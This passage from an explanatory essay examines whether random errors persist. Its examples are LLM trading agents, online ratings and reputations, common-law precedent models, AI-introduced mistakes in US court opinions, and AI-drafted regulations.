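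Investment choices can also vary when the context stays the same. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) found that repeated runs with identical settings produced substantially different trades and cumulative returns. This was true even of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose overall mix of trades was fairly stable. *TrustTrade* (2026) reports similar differences between trading agents that faced identical market conditions.

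*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) replayed situations from live trading and measured the economic cost of variation in the models' choices. When each situation was presented three times without the option of staying out of the market, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35 percent of situations, and two Qwen 3.7 models did so in 90 to 95 percent. The variation had no measurable economic cost, because the choices that varied did as well as those that didn't, and selection was close to chance throughout. Individual runs could still leave an investor with different amounts of money, even if the variation costs nothing on average.

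Other tests found more consistent behaviour. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), each model made a portfolio decision 90 times, 30 at each of three levels of risk, and most models' answers clustered tightly. But a consistent model can still be biased towards more or less risk. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) collected 100 answers from each of three models to a questionnaire about investing. Only Gemini answered consistently, but on average GPT was the most willing to take risks and Llama the least. Someone who followed the same model's advice for decades might be exposed to its bias the whole time.

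In lending, too, consistency can hide a bias. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) used groups of 1 to 50 agents, built on two small Llama models, to decide real credit applications. As the groups grew, their decisions first became less reproducible, then more reproducible as the agents began giving almost every application the same answer. Arcuschin and colleagues ran their search for hidden influences on Gemma's loan decisions five times. They found a gender effect in all five runs and effects of formal tone and English proficiency in four, and no effect reversed direction between runs. Errors like these would accumulate in borrowers' capital the way a bias does.

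AI could also reduce the noise that now comes from people. Menkveld, in *AI "Errors"*, compares 158 AI estimates of six trends in financial data with estimates from 164 human research teams given the same data and instructions. Some human estimates were below −100,000 percent a year, while the AI estimates had no such extremes. Variance depends on squared errors, so one error 100 times the usual size adds as much to the variance of an accumulated stock as 10,000 ordinary ones. Replacing human analysts with AI might therefore slow the growth of accumulated error even if the typical error stayed the same size, as long as the AI's errors were not much more correlated with one another than the analysts' errors.

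## Do errors in ratings and reputations persist?

An error that affects a firm's capital persists because the money stays in the firm. An error in a reputation can persist because people look at past ratings when they decide whom to hire, and only those they hire get new ratings. Suppose two equally good plumbers join a website where customers rate local tradespeople. By chance, one gets three stars from their first customer and the other gets five. The next customer picks the plumber with five stars, who does the job well and gets another good review. That plumber now has a longer and better record than the other.

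An early rating may also sway how later customers judge the work. Its error persists in a reputation only to the extent that later ratings depend on it. If the early rating affected neither customers' choices nor their judgement, its error would average out as more ratings came in.

### How much of an early lead survives?

A real market has only one history, which makes it hard to tell whether a hit song was better than its rivals or just luckier. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran the same market several times. In the Music Lab experiments, 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs, and their downloads served to measure each song's quality. The rest joined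 one of eight separate "worlds", where every song started with no downloads and they also saw how often earlier members of their world had downloaded each song.

Salganik and colleagues ran two experiments, each with about 700 people per world. One listed the songs in random order and the other listed them by popularity. In every world, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between equally large groups of independent choosers. Both effects were stronger when the songs were listed by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

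Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed these data and found that the worlds were correcting themselves. It compared the songs' quality with their downloads in the earlier and later halves of each world. Averaged over the eight worlds in each condition, the rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78 with random order and from 0.57 to 0.66 with the sorted list, although it fell in one of the 16 worlds. Samples of independent choosers reached only 0.79 and 0.75 in the later half, because samples of this size are noisy. So the early errors had almost stopped affecting new downloads when the order was random, and had lost about two-thirds of their effect when the list was sorted.

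Salganik and colleagues, by contrast, thought that more participants would probably not have changed their results much, because the differences between worlds had been fairly stable. Both findings can be right, because Salganik and colleagues measured each song's share of all downloads to date, including early ones, whereas van de Rijt ranked the songs by new downloads. A better song can also regain first place while the size of its lead still differs between worlds.

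A worse option can hold its lead only if the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as high as its share of past choices. Suppose 15 percent of people would choose song A over song B if they didn't know what others had chosen, but 95 of the first 100 happen to choose A. If each later person's chance of choosing A is halfway between 15 percent and A's current share, that share falls to about 55 percent after 400 choices and 23 percent after 10,000, and it keeps falling toward 15 percent.

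But A's surplus of downloads keeps growing, from 80 more than it deserved at the start to about 800 after 10,000 choices, because each new listener still gives some weight to its popularity. If the bands earn money from every download, the error in their earnings grows too, even though the error in their shares fades.

*Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' download counts partway through, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Yet van de Rijt found that in all 20 pairs of songs where the swap had favoured the worse one, the better song then gained ground on it. Although the song that had been on top was now at the bottom of a long list, later participants downloaded it 75 times and its replacement 74 times in one world, and 99 times to 58 in the other.

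### What does a lucky start lead to?

The songs' early leads arose by chance during the experiment. Van de Rijt and other researchers had also handed out early successes at random on real websites. Healy (2014), in *Success Breeds Success up to a Point*, describes the four experiments:

- On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the researchers donated to 100 of 200 new projects that had no funding. Of these, 70 percent attracted further donors, compared with 39 percent of the others. The average number of further donations was 2.49 instead of 1.11.
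- On the review site Epinions, they took 305 new reviews and rated some of them "very helpful". Two weeks later, those reviews had received 14.9 further positive ratings on average, and the rest had received 11.4.
- On Wikipedia, they gave awards to some of 521 highly productive editors, who had received noticeably more awards from other editors a month later.
- On the petition site Change.org, they added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 petitions. The long-term effect was in the same direction but weaker.

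The gaps lasted until the observations ended, but a bigger boost added little. In a test on Kickstarter, 32 percent of projects with no initial donation attracted a donor, compared with 74 percent after one donation and 87 percent after four. The difference between one and four could be due to chance. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) adds that help had much more effect on those who started with very little. The donations also made no detectable difference to how many projects reached their funding goal, according to van de Rijt, so the lasting gain in supporters apparently did not change the outcome that mattered most to the projects.

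Because the researchers chose whom to help at random, differences in quality cannot explain these gaps. But they had judged all the Epinions reviews very helpful, and the Wikipedia editors were among the most productive 1 percent, so these two experiments can't show whether a lucky start would also give poor work a lasting advantage.

People may also come to deserve an award they had not earned. In an earlier Wikipedia trial, *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* (Restivo and van de Rijt, 2012) found that giving editors an award at random made them six times as likely to receive further awards, but also raised their productivity by 60 percent, so they earned some of their later reputation. If a good rating brings the plumber more practice, the plumber may similarly come to deserve it, although the rival who missed that practice would still be worse off.

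### Why did readers correct bad votes but not good ones?

Ratings can be too high or too low, so an experiment that adds both false up-votes and false down-votes is a closer match for zero-mean error. *Social influence bias* (2013), by Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor, reports such an experiment on readers' comments on a news site. It covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. According to Observatório da Imprensa, the researchers gave 4,049 comments a false up-vote and 1,942 a false down-vote as soon as they appeared, and left the others alone.

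After a false up-vote, the next reader was 32 percent more likely to vote the comment up, and the comment's final score was 25 percent higher on average. A false down-vote attracted more down-votes but even more up-votes, which corrected the error. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* notes that comments given a false down-vote ended up slightly ahead of untouched ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

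Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers copied a negative vote while others opposed it, and the two groups cancelled out. False up-votes and down-votes both drew more people to vote, and people on this site tended to vote up. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, told MIT News that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site's comment threads had a positive bias overall. The effect of up-votes appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT, fun or general news. Unlike Music Lab, the study had no separate measure of quality, so it doesn't show whether false votes affected good comments less than bad ones.

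False down-votes did lasting damage to scores on Reddit. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) added random votes to 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments and recorded their scores four days later. The last column of the table gives the average effect if false up-votes and down-votes were equally common, counting an unclear change as zero.

| | After a false up-vote | After a false down-vote | Average of the two |
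|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site | +25% | no clear change | +12.5% |
| Posts on Reddit | +11% | −5% | +3% |
| Comments on Reddit | no clear change | −37% | −19% |

Although the errors that the researchers introduced in the first vote averaged zero, they would therefore have made final scores too high on the news site and too low among Reddit comments.

One likely reason is that readers can correct only what they see. Reddit ranks comments by score and by default shows only the top 200, whereas the news site ordered them by time. A down-voted comment on Reddit may drop out of view before anyone can vote it back up. The comparison is only suggestive because the experiments differed in other ways. For example, Glenski and Weninger delayed many of their votes by up to an hour.

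Van de Rijt tested the role of visibility more directly. In an online experiment, 5,068 people chose between two options on seven questions, such as which of two film stars should be president. When participants couldn't see other people's choices, between 31 and 41 percent chose the less popular option. Van de Rijt then gave that option a false lead, showing it with about 93 percent of past choices. The first hundred people to see the false lead chose the less popular option about half the time, and later participants chose it less often. On all seven questions, the more popular option ended up with a majority.

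In another version, participants saw only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked the worse option, the computer recorded the same choice for the new participant. At the start, when 93 percent of predecessors had picked the worse option, this would happen to about 86 percent of people. The worse option took over permanently on two of the seven questions. On those two, 54 and 55 percent of the people who could still choose preferred it, compared with 40 and 31 percent of those who knew nothing about its popularity. So a false lead was much harder to correct when it also kept people from seeing the better option.

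### The hot stove effect

People who repeat what worked and drop what failed become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. They stop trying those options, so they collect no evidence that would correct the mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, because someone burned by a hot stove may avoid cold stoves too and never learn that they are safe.

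Suppose 100 equally good plumbers join the ratings website, and each deserves four stars. Each customer's rating is equally likely to be one star too high or one star too low. After one job each, about 50 plumbers have five stars and about 50 have three. Customers hire only plumbers who average at least four stars, so those with three get no more work. The others do a second job. About half of them get another five and keep an average of five, and the rest get a three and drop to an average of four.

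The plumbers' ratings now average 3.75 stars, a quarter of a star too low, because the lucky plumbers' extra reviews pull their ratings back towards the true four stars, while the unlucky ones keep the rating they got on their first job. An auditor who checked the reviewers for bias would find none, because their errors cancel out across the 150 reviews, which average exactly four.

If customers followed this rule for long enough, every plumber would drop below four stars, for the same reason that a random walk is certain to return to zero. Their final ratings would average about 3.4 stars.

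*How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd* found that, across more than 80 million online ratings, items with high averages attracted more new ratings than items with low ones. In its simulations, this pattern made average ratings too low, especially for items with few ratings, which then ranked lower than their quality warranted. An experiment and large sets of real ratings showed the predicted biases. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* applies the same reasoning to people's opinions of each other. A bad first impression lasts longer than a good one because it makes further contact less likely, but it is more likely to change if the two people meet often anyway.

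Ratings can identify good sellers quickly if the sellers make enough sales. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and estimated that after 25 transactions, ratings identify a seller's type correctly more than 95 percent of the time. But in the plumbers' example, half would never get past their first job, so they would not reach 25 transactions.

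Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when learning is slower, less precise or more forgetful. If half of the plumbers with three stars got a second job anyway, the average rating would rise from 3.75 to about 3.88 stars, halving the bias. But some plumbers with bad ratings really are bad, and second chances send more customers to them.

### What if a model does the rating?

These experiments measured how people respond to other people's choices and ratings. They do not show how far people would follow a language model's scores, or how far the model's later scores would depend on its earlier ones. They do suggest checking whether a model's output changes the evidence used in the next assessment when it screens job applicants, ranks sellers or summarises reviews.

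A screening model that wrongly rejects an apprentice builder twice for the same reason has repeated an error, but the first rejection need not have caused the second. It would have done so if it had left the apprentice with a year without work to explain in the next application. The hot stove effect could also arise in the employer's records, because an employer finds out when a recruit performs badly but rarely when a rejected applicant does well elsewhere. If the employer retrained the model on its own staff's performance, the new data would include mistaken hires but not mistaken rejections. Other employers could still discover the apprentice's ability, unless their models made the same mistake.

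Whether an error in a ranking persists depends largely on how far down the list people look. In Music Lab, sorting the list slowed correction but didn't prevent it, and participants could scroll through all 48 songs. A shopping assistant that recommends a single seller would be closer to the version of van de Rijt's experiment in which many people never saw the alternative.

Everyone who reads a summary of reviews sees the same judgement. Suppose a model summarises 40 reviews of the florist and gives too much weight to two complaints about late deliveries. Customers who read the summary might look out for lateness and mention it in their own reviews, so the next summary would have more complaints to include. If they judged only by their own deliveries, their reviews would instead dilute the two complaints. A site could test this by showing the summary to a random half of customers and comparing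 their reviews with those of the other half.

Replacing human judgement with a model may also remove some accidental protection against the hot stove effect. Customers forget bad reviews, misread them or hire whichever plumber is free, which gives badly reviewed plumbers a second chance. A model that applies the same cutoff to everyone and uses every rating gives fewer second chances. Random variation between the model's runs could restore some of them, since a plumber it usually ranks too low would occasionally rank near the top and get a job.

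## Do errors in precedents and rules wash out?

A court's mistake can last because later courts have a duty to follow it, whereas customers are free to ignore a plumber's low rating. In common-law countries such as the US and the UK, appeal courts make much of the law by deciding cases. Their decisions become precedents, which bind later judges even if they would have decided the original case differently.

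The American judge Benjamin Cardozo thought that judges' errors would wash out. "The eccentricities of judges balance one another," he wrote in 1921. He argued that friction between judges who reason from history or from philosophy, and who fear change or want it, produces law that is better on average than what each contributed.

*The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) uses a mathematical model to find out when Cardozo would be right. Some judges in the model are unbiased, and the rest are evenly split between those who favour one side in a type of dispute and those who favour the other. In the simplest version, cases go to judges at random, so the errors in the rules they make average zero.

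### A rule about dog bites

An unleashed dog bites someone, and a court must decide whether the owner was negligent. The answer depends only on how aggressive the dog is and how crowded the place is. Each is measured from 0 to 1, and all combinations are equally common. A leash is worth the trouble if the two numbers add up to at least 1, so the owner should be liable in exactly those cases.

In the first case to reach an appeal court, only the dog's aggressiveness comes up. The judge sets a threshold, A, and owners are liable if their dogs are at least that aggressive. With A at 0.5, the rule gives the wrong result in a quarter of all cases. For example, the owner of a dog that scores 0.6 is liable even in woodland with a crowding score of 0.2, although the total is only 0.8. On a graph of the two scores, the owners wrongly held liable fill a triangle with two sides of 0.5 and an area of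 1/8. The rule also wrongly excuses owners of calmer dogs in crowded places, who fill a triangle of the same size.

Later, another judge hears a case in which the location matters. This judge can distinguish the case, which means accepting the precedent but limiting it because of a fact the earlier court did not consider. The aggressiveness threshold must stay at 0.5, but the judge can add a crowding threshold on each side of it. A judge who minds both kinds of mistake equally will make owners of calmer dogs liable where crowding is at least 0.75, and excuse owners of more aggressive dogs where it is below 0.25. The remaining mistakes fill four right triangles with legs of 0.25, whose total area is 1/8, half the previous share of wrong results.

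A judge who favours owners minds wrongly blaming an owner more than wrongly excusing one. If the judge minds it β times as much, A will be β/(1 + β), so a judge who minds it three times as much sets A at 0.75. After the later judge has added location, the share of wrong results is

½ × [A₁² + (1 − A₁)²] × [A₂² + (1 − A₂)²]

where A₁ is the original threshold and A₂ is the one that the later judge would have chosen. The table gives some examples.

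| Original threshold | Wrong results at first | After a balanced later judge (0.5) | After a later judge who favours owners (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 31% | 15.6% | 19.5% |
| 0 or 1 | 50% | 25% | 31% |

The original judge's lean washes out in one respect, because the later judge's views determine which side benefits from the remaining mistakes. If the later judge is balanced, owners are wrongly blamed exactly as often as they are wrongly excused, whatever the original judge preferred.

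But it leaves the law less precise. Suppose the original judge is equally likely to set the threshold at 0.25 or 0.75. Either choice leaves a balanced later judge with about three more wrong results per hundred cases than the correct threshold of 0.5 would. The opposite errors cancel in the average threshold but not in the number of wrong results, just as the plumber's wrong refusal and the florist's wrong approval cancelled in the approval rate but not in their credit scores.

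### The Cardozo theorem

Changing a precedent costs a judge effort. It takes extra research and writing, the judge may have to persuade colleagues, and others may criticise the result. Gennaioli and Shleifer call this cost k. Their main result, which they named the Cardozo theorem, has two parts:

- There is some positive level of k at or below which distinguishing precedents is beneficial on average.
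- However polarised the judges are, society therefore does better if changing the law costs them nothing than if the cost is so high that they never do it.

In the proof, if no judge ever changes the law, society bears the average loss from one randomly chosen judge's rule. If judges can change it freely, the expected loss is that loss multiplied by the average of A₁² + (1 − A₁)², which cannot exceed 1. For judges at 0.25 and 0.75, this multiplier is 0.625, so the share of wrong results falls from 31 to 19.5 percent. Society gains because the changed law takes account of another relevant fact, even if the judge who introduced that fact wanted to help one side.

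The theorem averages over all the paths the law could take, so an individual society can do worse. Suppose wrongly excusing an owner costs society $300 and a needless leash costs $100. An extreme judge first makes every owner liable, which is wrong in half of all cases and costs an average of $50 per case. An equally extreme judge on the other side then uses location to excuse almost every owner, which is also wrong in half of all cases but costs an average of $150 per case.

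If the same two judges had come in the opposite order, the cost would have fallen from $150 to $50. Both orders are equally likely, so the average cost is $100 before and after the change. But a society that gets the original order pays $150 per case from then on, because the model contains no further facts for a later judge to introduce.

Gennaioli and Shleifer also show that the law would rarely reach the best possible rule with two factors. It would do so only if all judges were unbiased, k were low enough, and both kinds of mistake harmed society equally. The last condition is necessary because even an unbiased judge can set an unhelpful precedent. If wrongly excusing an owner does three times as much harm as wrongly blaming one, the best threshold based on aggressiveness alone is 0.25. Once location matters too, the best threshold for aggressiveness is 0.5, but the later judge has to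 keep 0.25. Society's losses end up 25 percent higher than necessary, even though both judges were unbiased.

In 2001, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway gave a broader account of path dependence in the common law, describing three ways the order of cases could shape it. People adapt to a rule by writing contracts and buying insurance that rely on it, which makes replacing it more expensive. Legal change also tends to come in short bursts between long stable periods, and earlier law limits the options in each burst. Finally, when a court chooses among more than two rules, the order in which it considers them can determine the result.

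That last effect needs no mistakes at all. Imagine a court of three judges choosing among a strict, a moderate and a lenient rule:

- Judge A prefers strict to moderate and moderate to lenient.
- Judge B prefers moderate to lenient and lenient to strict.
- Judge C prefers lenient to strict and strict to moderate.

The strict rule beats the moderate one by two votes to one, moderate beats lenient, and lenient beats strict. If the court first decides between strict and moderate, and then between the winner and lenient, it ends up with the lenient rule. If it starts with moderate against lenient, it ends up with the strict one. Hathaway explains how early cases can have lasting effects but does not measure how often the resulting law is worse than an achievable alternative.

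### What if all judges relied on one model?

Cardozo's argument depends on judges being different. Gennaioli and Shleifer show that disagreement also gives them a reason to revise the law. In their model, a judge distinguishes a precedent only if the gain is at least k. The gain is half of

(A₂ − A₁)² + 2A₁(1 − A₁)A₂(1 − A₂)

The squared difference is how much a judge benefits from replacing another judge's lean with their own. The rest is the benefit of a more precise rule, which exists even if the two judges agree.

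A judge at 0.75 gains 0.16 from revising a precedent set at 0.25, but only 0.035 from revising one set by a like-minded judge. If revising a precedent also loses the judge k = 0.1, the judge will revise an opponent's precedent but not a like-minded judge's. When all judges have similar views and k is this high, they never revise the first precedent.

Suppose every judge follows the advice of one AI model, which is biased toward owners and recommends a threshold of 0.75. The first precedent is wrong in 31 percent of cases, and no later judge has enough reason to revise it. If half the judges used a model with the opposite bias, one of them would eventually revise the precedent, and the share of wrong results would fall to 19.5 percent.

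Judges can agree too much even if they all want what is best for society. With k still at 0.1, balanced judges at 0.5 would gain only 0.0625 from adding location, which is less than k, so they would leave the first rule in place and be wrong in 25 percent of cases. Judges split between 0.25 and 0.75 would be wrong in only 19.5 percent. Gennaioli and Shleifer prove more generally that some polarisation can improve the law for certain values of k, although too much makes it worse.

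AI might also make precedents easier to revise, because much of k is the effort of research and writing, which AI could reduce. If k fell to 0.03, even like-minded judges would find it worthwhile to add location. Whether a shared model stopped the law from changing would therefore depend on how much it reduced both the differences between judges and the work of changing a precedent.

Even if rules were easier to revise, the law would still favour owners. If both judges followed the model's advice of 0.75, the final rule would wrongly excuse nine owners for every one it wrongly blamed. Independent judges might make a rule on dog bites that favours defendants and a rule on faulty products that favours victims, but a model that leaned the same way on both subjects would tilt both rules in the same direction.

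These calculations assume that judges follow the model's recommendations. It is uncertain how far they would, but *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines for US judges, warns them against becoming "anchored" to an AI system's answer and trusting it without checking. If judges used several models, their decisions would regain some variety, but only to the extent that the models made different mistakes.

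### Overruling and gradual change

Courts can also overrule a precedent, replacing it outright. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, model this with aggressiveness as the only factor. A judge overrules if the squared gap between the existing threshold and the one the judge prefers is at least 2k.

If judges' views are close together, the first precedent again stands permanently. If their views are further apart, judges who favour owners and judges who favour victims overrule each other, and the law swings between the two positions unless an unbiased judge decides the first case. If their views are even further apart, unbiased judges also start overruling the others, and the law moves among all three positions.

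These swings don't improve the law on average. An unbiased judge may replace a bad rule, but a biased judge is just as willing to replace a good one. Apart from a constant, society's expected loss is proportional to

variance of the rule + (average rule − best rule)²

If judges' leans cancel, the average rule can equal the best one, but the loss from the variance remains.

However, overruling keeps errors from accumulating. A judge who replaces a threshold also discards its error, so r, the share of the old deviation that survives, is 0. The law's error is therefore no larger than that of the latest judge to change it.

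The law would improve if judges replaced bad rules more often than good ones, but the effort of changing a rule (k) can have the opposite effect. *The Evolution of Precedent* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2005) gives an example with two breeds of dog. The best rule makes owners liable for every bite except one by a golden retriever that someone has kicked. The first judge makes owners liable for every bite. A sensible later judge might not bother to change this rule to excuse the owners of kicked retrievers. A judge who strongly sides with dogs has more to gain from changing it, and excuses the owners of kicked pit bulls as well. If unbiased judges find it easier to change the law, perhaps because their colleagues respect them more, the law can reach the best rule, provided the other judges aren't too extreme.

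Litigants might also help correct bad rules. The economists Paul Rubin and George Priest each argued in 1977 that people are more likely to fight over inefficient rules than efficient ones, so bad rules come up for review more often. Gennaioli and Shleifer reply that people also appeal against good rules when they expect a sympathetic court. In their model, this removes any tendency for the law to improve.

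The law behaves differently if bigger changes take judges more effort. Each new rule is then a compromise:

new rule = old rule × c/(1 + c) + judge's preferred rule × 1/(1 + c)

where c measures how quickly the effort rises with the size of the change. This is the equation for mean reversion, with r = c/(1 + c). The variance of the law settles at the variance of judges' preferences divided by 1 + 2c. If c is 9, r is 0.9, and the spread of the law levels off at 23 percent of the spread among judges.

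Fernandez and Ponzetto (2010), in *Stare Decisis*, argue that real case law develops in this gradual way. Judges have to present their decisions as consistent with precedent, and larger departures are harder to justify. In their model, case law keeps changing but always tends back towards the judges' average view, which is the best rule if their biases balance. In that case, Cardozo's claim holds within a single history as well as on average across many.

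In this model, judges' independent errors do not follow a random walk, because each judge has a view of the right rule that precedent did not shape. But lawyers learn what the law is, and to some extent what it should be, by reading precedents, so some fraction h of the law's current deviation probably carries over into the next judge's view. This raises r to (c + h)/(1 + c). With c at 9 and h at 0.5, r is 0.95, and the half-life of an error is about 14 decisions instead of 7. With h at 1, r is 1 and the law does follow a random walk.

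A shared AI model would also change the level the law returns to. When judges are independent and c is 9, the law's typical error is about a quarter of a typical judge's. If every judge took their preferred rule from the same model, the law would converge on the model's view, including all of its error.

Both pairs of economists model differences in judges' values. Fernandez and Ponzetto explicitly leave out mistakes in applying a rule to the facts, which they treat as noise that does not affect the rule. An AI model that misjudges the facts of a case may harm the people involved without changing the law. The mistake becomes part of a precedent only if the court relies on it when explaining its decision.

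### How AI errors get into court opinions

US federal judges say they rarely use AI to write their opinions. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60 percent had used AI in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. According to LawNext, 1.8 percent (two judges) used it to draft documents for filing, such as orders and opinions, and the same share used it to "make decisions".

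These figures may be too low, because some judges may not have wanted to admit to using AI and several did not know how their staff used it. The overall margin of error is about 9 percentage points, and only six appeals judges replied, although their courts set the precedents that bind others. Use may also have grown since the survey. In December 2026 the law professor Lessig (2026) discussed "the rise of AI written judicial opinions" in *Against AI-Shaming v2*.

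The most common use was legal research, which 30 percent of judges reported. This could affect precedent even if a judge writes every word of the opinion, because a research tool influences which cases the judge reads and cites. Some judges and lawyers also copy lists of citations from earlier opinions, as The Washington Times (2025) notes. If a tool ranked cases by how often courts had cited them, each citation of a poorly chosen case could make further citations more likely, as in Pólya's urn.

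A withdrawn opinion from New Jersey shows how an AI error can start to spread. On June 30, 2025, US District Judge Julien Neals's court published an opinion allowing a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix to continue. In a letter to the courts' administrators, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that chambers had released an unreviewed draft by mistake.

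The opinion contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of three earlier cases, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Lawyers for investors in a different lawsuit had already cited it to support their own case. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of AI errors in legal documents, told The Washington Times that this was how the errors were discovered. A lawyer for CorMedix listed them in a letter on July 22, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. Neals wrote that one reason for removing it was to stop people from relying on it in future cases.

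In Mississippi, an error in a court order survived the first correction. US District Judge Henry Wingate told the courts' administrators that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order blocking a state law. The order, dated July 20, 2025, named people who were not parties to the case and quoted phrases that were not in the law. The state's lawyers pointed out errors within two days, and the court replaced the order, but the new version still cited a case that does not exist. The news outlet Mississippi Today questioned the citation that month. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that an appeals court did not address it until October 2026. The appeals court set aside a later injunction by Wingate and ordered the case transferred to another judge.

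These incidents show how AI errors can enter case law, but they are not examples of zero-mean error. The three misreported New Jersey cases had all ended in dismissal, but the opinion described each as supporting investors. If the direction of each error were a coin toss, all three would still point the same way a quarter of the time, so these errors are not good evidence of a general lean. Both orders came from trial courts, whose decisions other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

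An invented case is also unusually easy to catch, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check citations and a search will show that the case doesn't exist. That search won't catch a tool that consistently reads real cases a little too broadly on some subjects and too narrowly on others. Nobody knows how often either kind of AI error remains in opinions. The federal courts' Administrative Office does not even keep statistics on judges who withdraw opinions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

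The responses so far mostly target fabrication. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that Wingate now requires a second review of every draft and a printed copy of every case it cites, and that Neals has banned staff from using AI to draft opinions. A New York bill would prohibit judges from relying on fabricated authority, according to the Post-Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the federal judiciary's wider effort to write AI rules has stalled, partly over how to define AI. Checking that every cited case exists would have caught the invented case in Mississippi, but not the invented parties or the phrases wrongly attributed to the law. It also wouldn't catch a slight misreading of a real case.

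### Statutes, agency rules and internal policies

Legislatures and agencies can replace a rule without reconciling the new one with the old, so a thorough rewrite can remove an old error completely. Until then, the error affects every decision made under the rule, so an error that was random when the rule was drafted becomes a constant bias in those decisions.

Suppose an AI system edits the bank's lending manual every month, starting from the previous month's version. Each edit contains an error that adds $1,000 a month to the town's business capital or takes $1,000 a month away, with equal probability, for as long as the edit remains in the manual. An error in the first month of a ten-year period affects the capital 120 times, one in the second month affects it 119 times, and so on. The spread of the total error after n months is

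$1,000 × √(1² + 2² + … + n²)

which is roughly $1,000 × n^1.5/√3. After ten years, it is about $764,000. If each error had affected only the month in which it occurred, the spread would have been about $11,000. Noise in a rule can therefore accumulate much faster than noise in individual decisions.

Rewriting the manual every January from the bank's original aims, without using the previous text, would reduce the spread after ten years to about $81,000. An amendment that changed only one paragraph would help less, because it would keep the errors in the rest. Similarly, a sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, but the old errors continue if the legislature renews the text without reconsidering it.

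The example assumes that nobody notices what is happening. In practice, a bank would probably tighten its manual if defaults rose sharply, but it would be slower to notice that the manual was too strict.

Correction may be harder in politics than in business. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson applied Arthur's ideas about competing technologies to political institutions and argued that early events could matter even more there. Laws apply to everyone, so people plan their lives around them. People prefer to join parties and movements they expect to succeed, and those in power can change the rules to strengthen their own position.

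Pierson also argued that the forces that might correct a bad choice are weaker in politics. A firm with a better product can take customers from its rivals, but nobody can set up a competing tax code in the same country. Politicians often care more about the next election than about effects decades away, and it is hard to tell which policy caused which result. Constitutions also deliberately make some changes difficult. These are reasons to expect r to be close to 1, or even above it, for some political institutions. But Pierson describes mechanisms and does not estimate how quickly errors in particular laws fade.

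The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson described something closer to a random walk in *Why Nations Fail* (2012). They argued that the institutions of similar societies slowly grow apart through "institutional drift". They compared this to genetic drift, in which chance makes a gene more or less common in an isolated population even if the gene is neither useful nor harmful. These differences may be small until a large shock magnifies them.

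Their best-known example is the Black Death, which killed so many people in the 14th century that labour became scarce across Europe. Peasants in England gained higher wages and more freedom, while landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually tightened their control. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this divergence to fairly small earlier differences, such as how well landlords were organised.

This resembles Arthur's model of competing technologies, in which a random lead has little effect until it is large enough to cause lock-in. But the European case is weak evidence that zero-mean errors accumulate. Europe had only one history, and the small differences may have had systematic causes that historians cannot now identify. Institutional drift also includes deliberate choices and the results of political conflict, which are not errors in the sense of wrong answers to a known question.

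Governments have begun to use AI to write and revise rules. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the United Arab Emirates planned to use it to help draft new laws and amend existing ones. In July 2025 The Washington Post described a US government tool that selected federal regulations for removal and had already processed more than 1,000 sections of housing rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini.

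None of these reports shows that AI has introduced errors that average out to zero. The US tool was meant to remove about half of all federal regulations, so any mistakes would probably have been mostly in one direction. The Emirati plan included using AI to track the effects of laws and suggest updates, which could correct errors if the data on those effects were reliable.

Public rules also face outside checks. US agencies usually have to publish a proposed regulation and consider comments on it, and people harmed by the final version can challenge it in court. A bank's lending manual goes through no such process. The plumber may never see the sentence that led to the refusal, and so cannot point out that it is wrong.

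## What happens when an AI system's output becomes its later input?

The errors in the bank's lending manual built up because the AI system started each edit from its own previous version. Similar loops occur when developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, when an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) reads its earlier notes, and when an assistant edits a document it has edited before. Researchers can restart these loops from the same point and run them many times, which they cannot do with a town or a legal system.

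### Models that learn from earlier models

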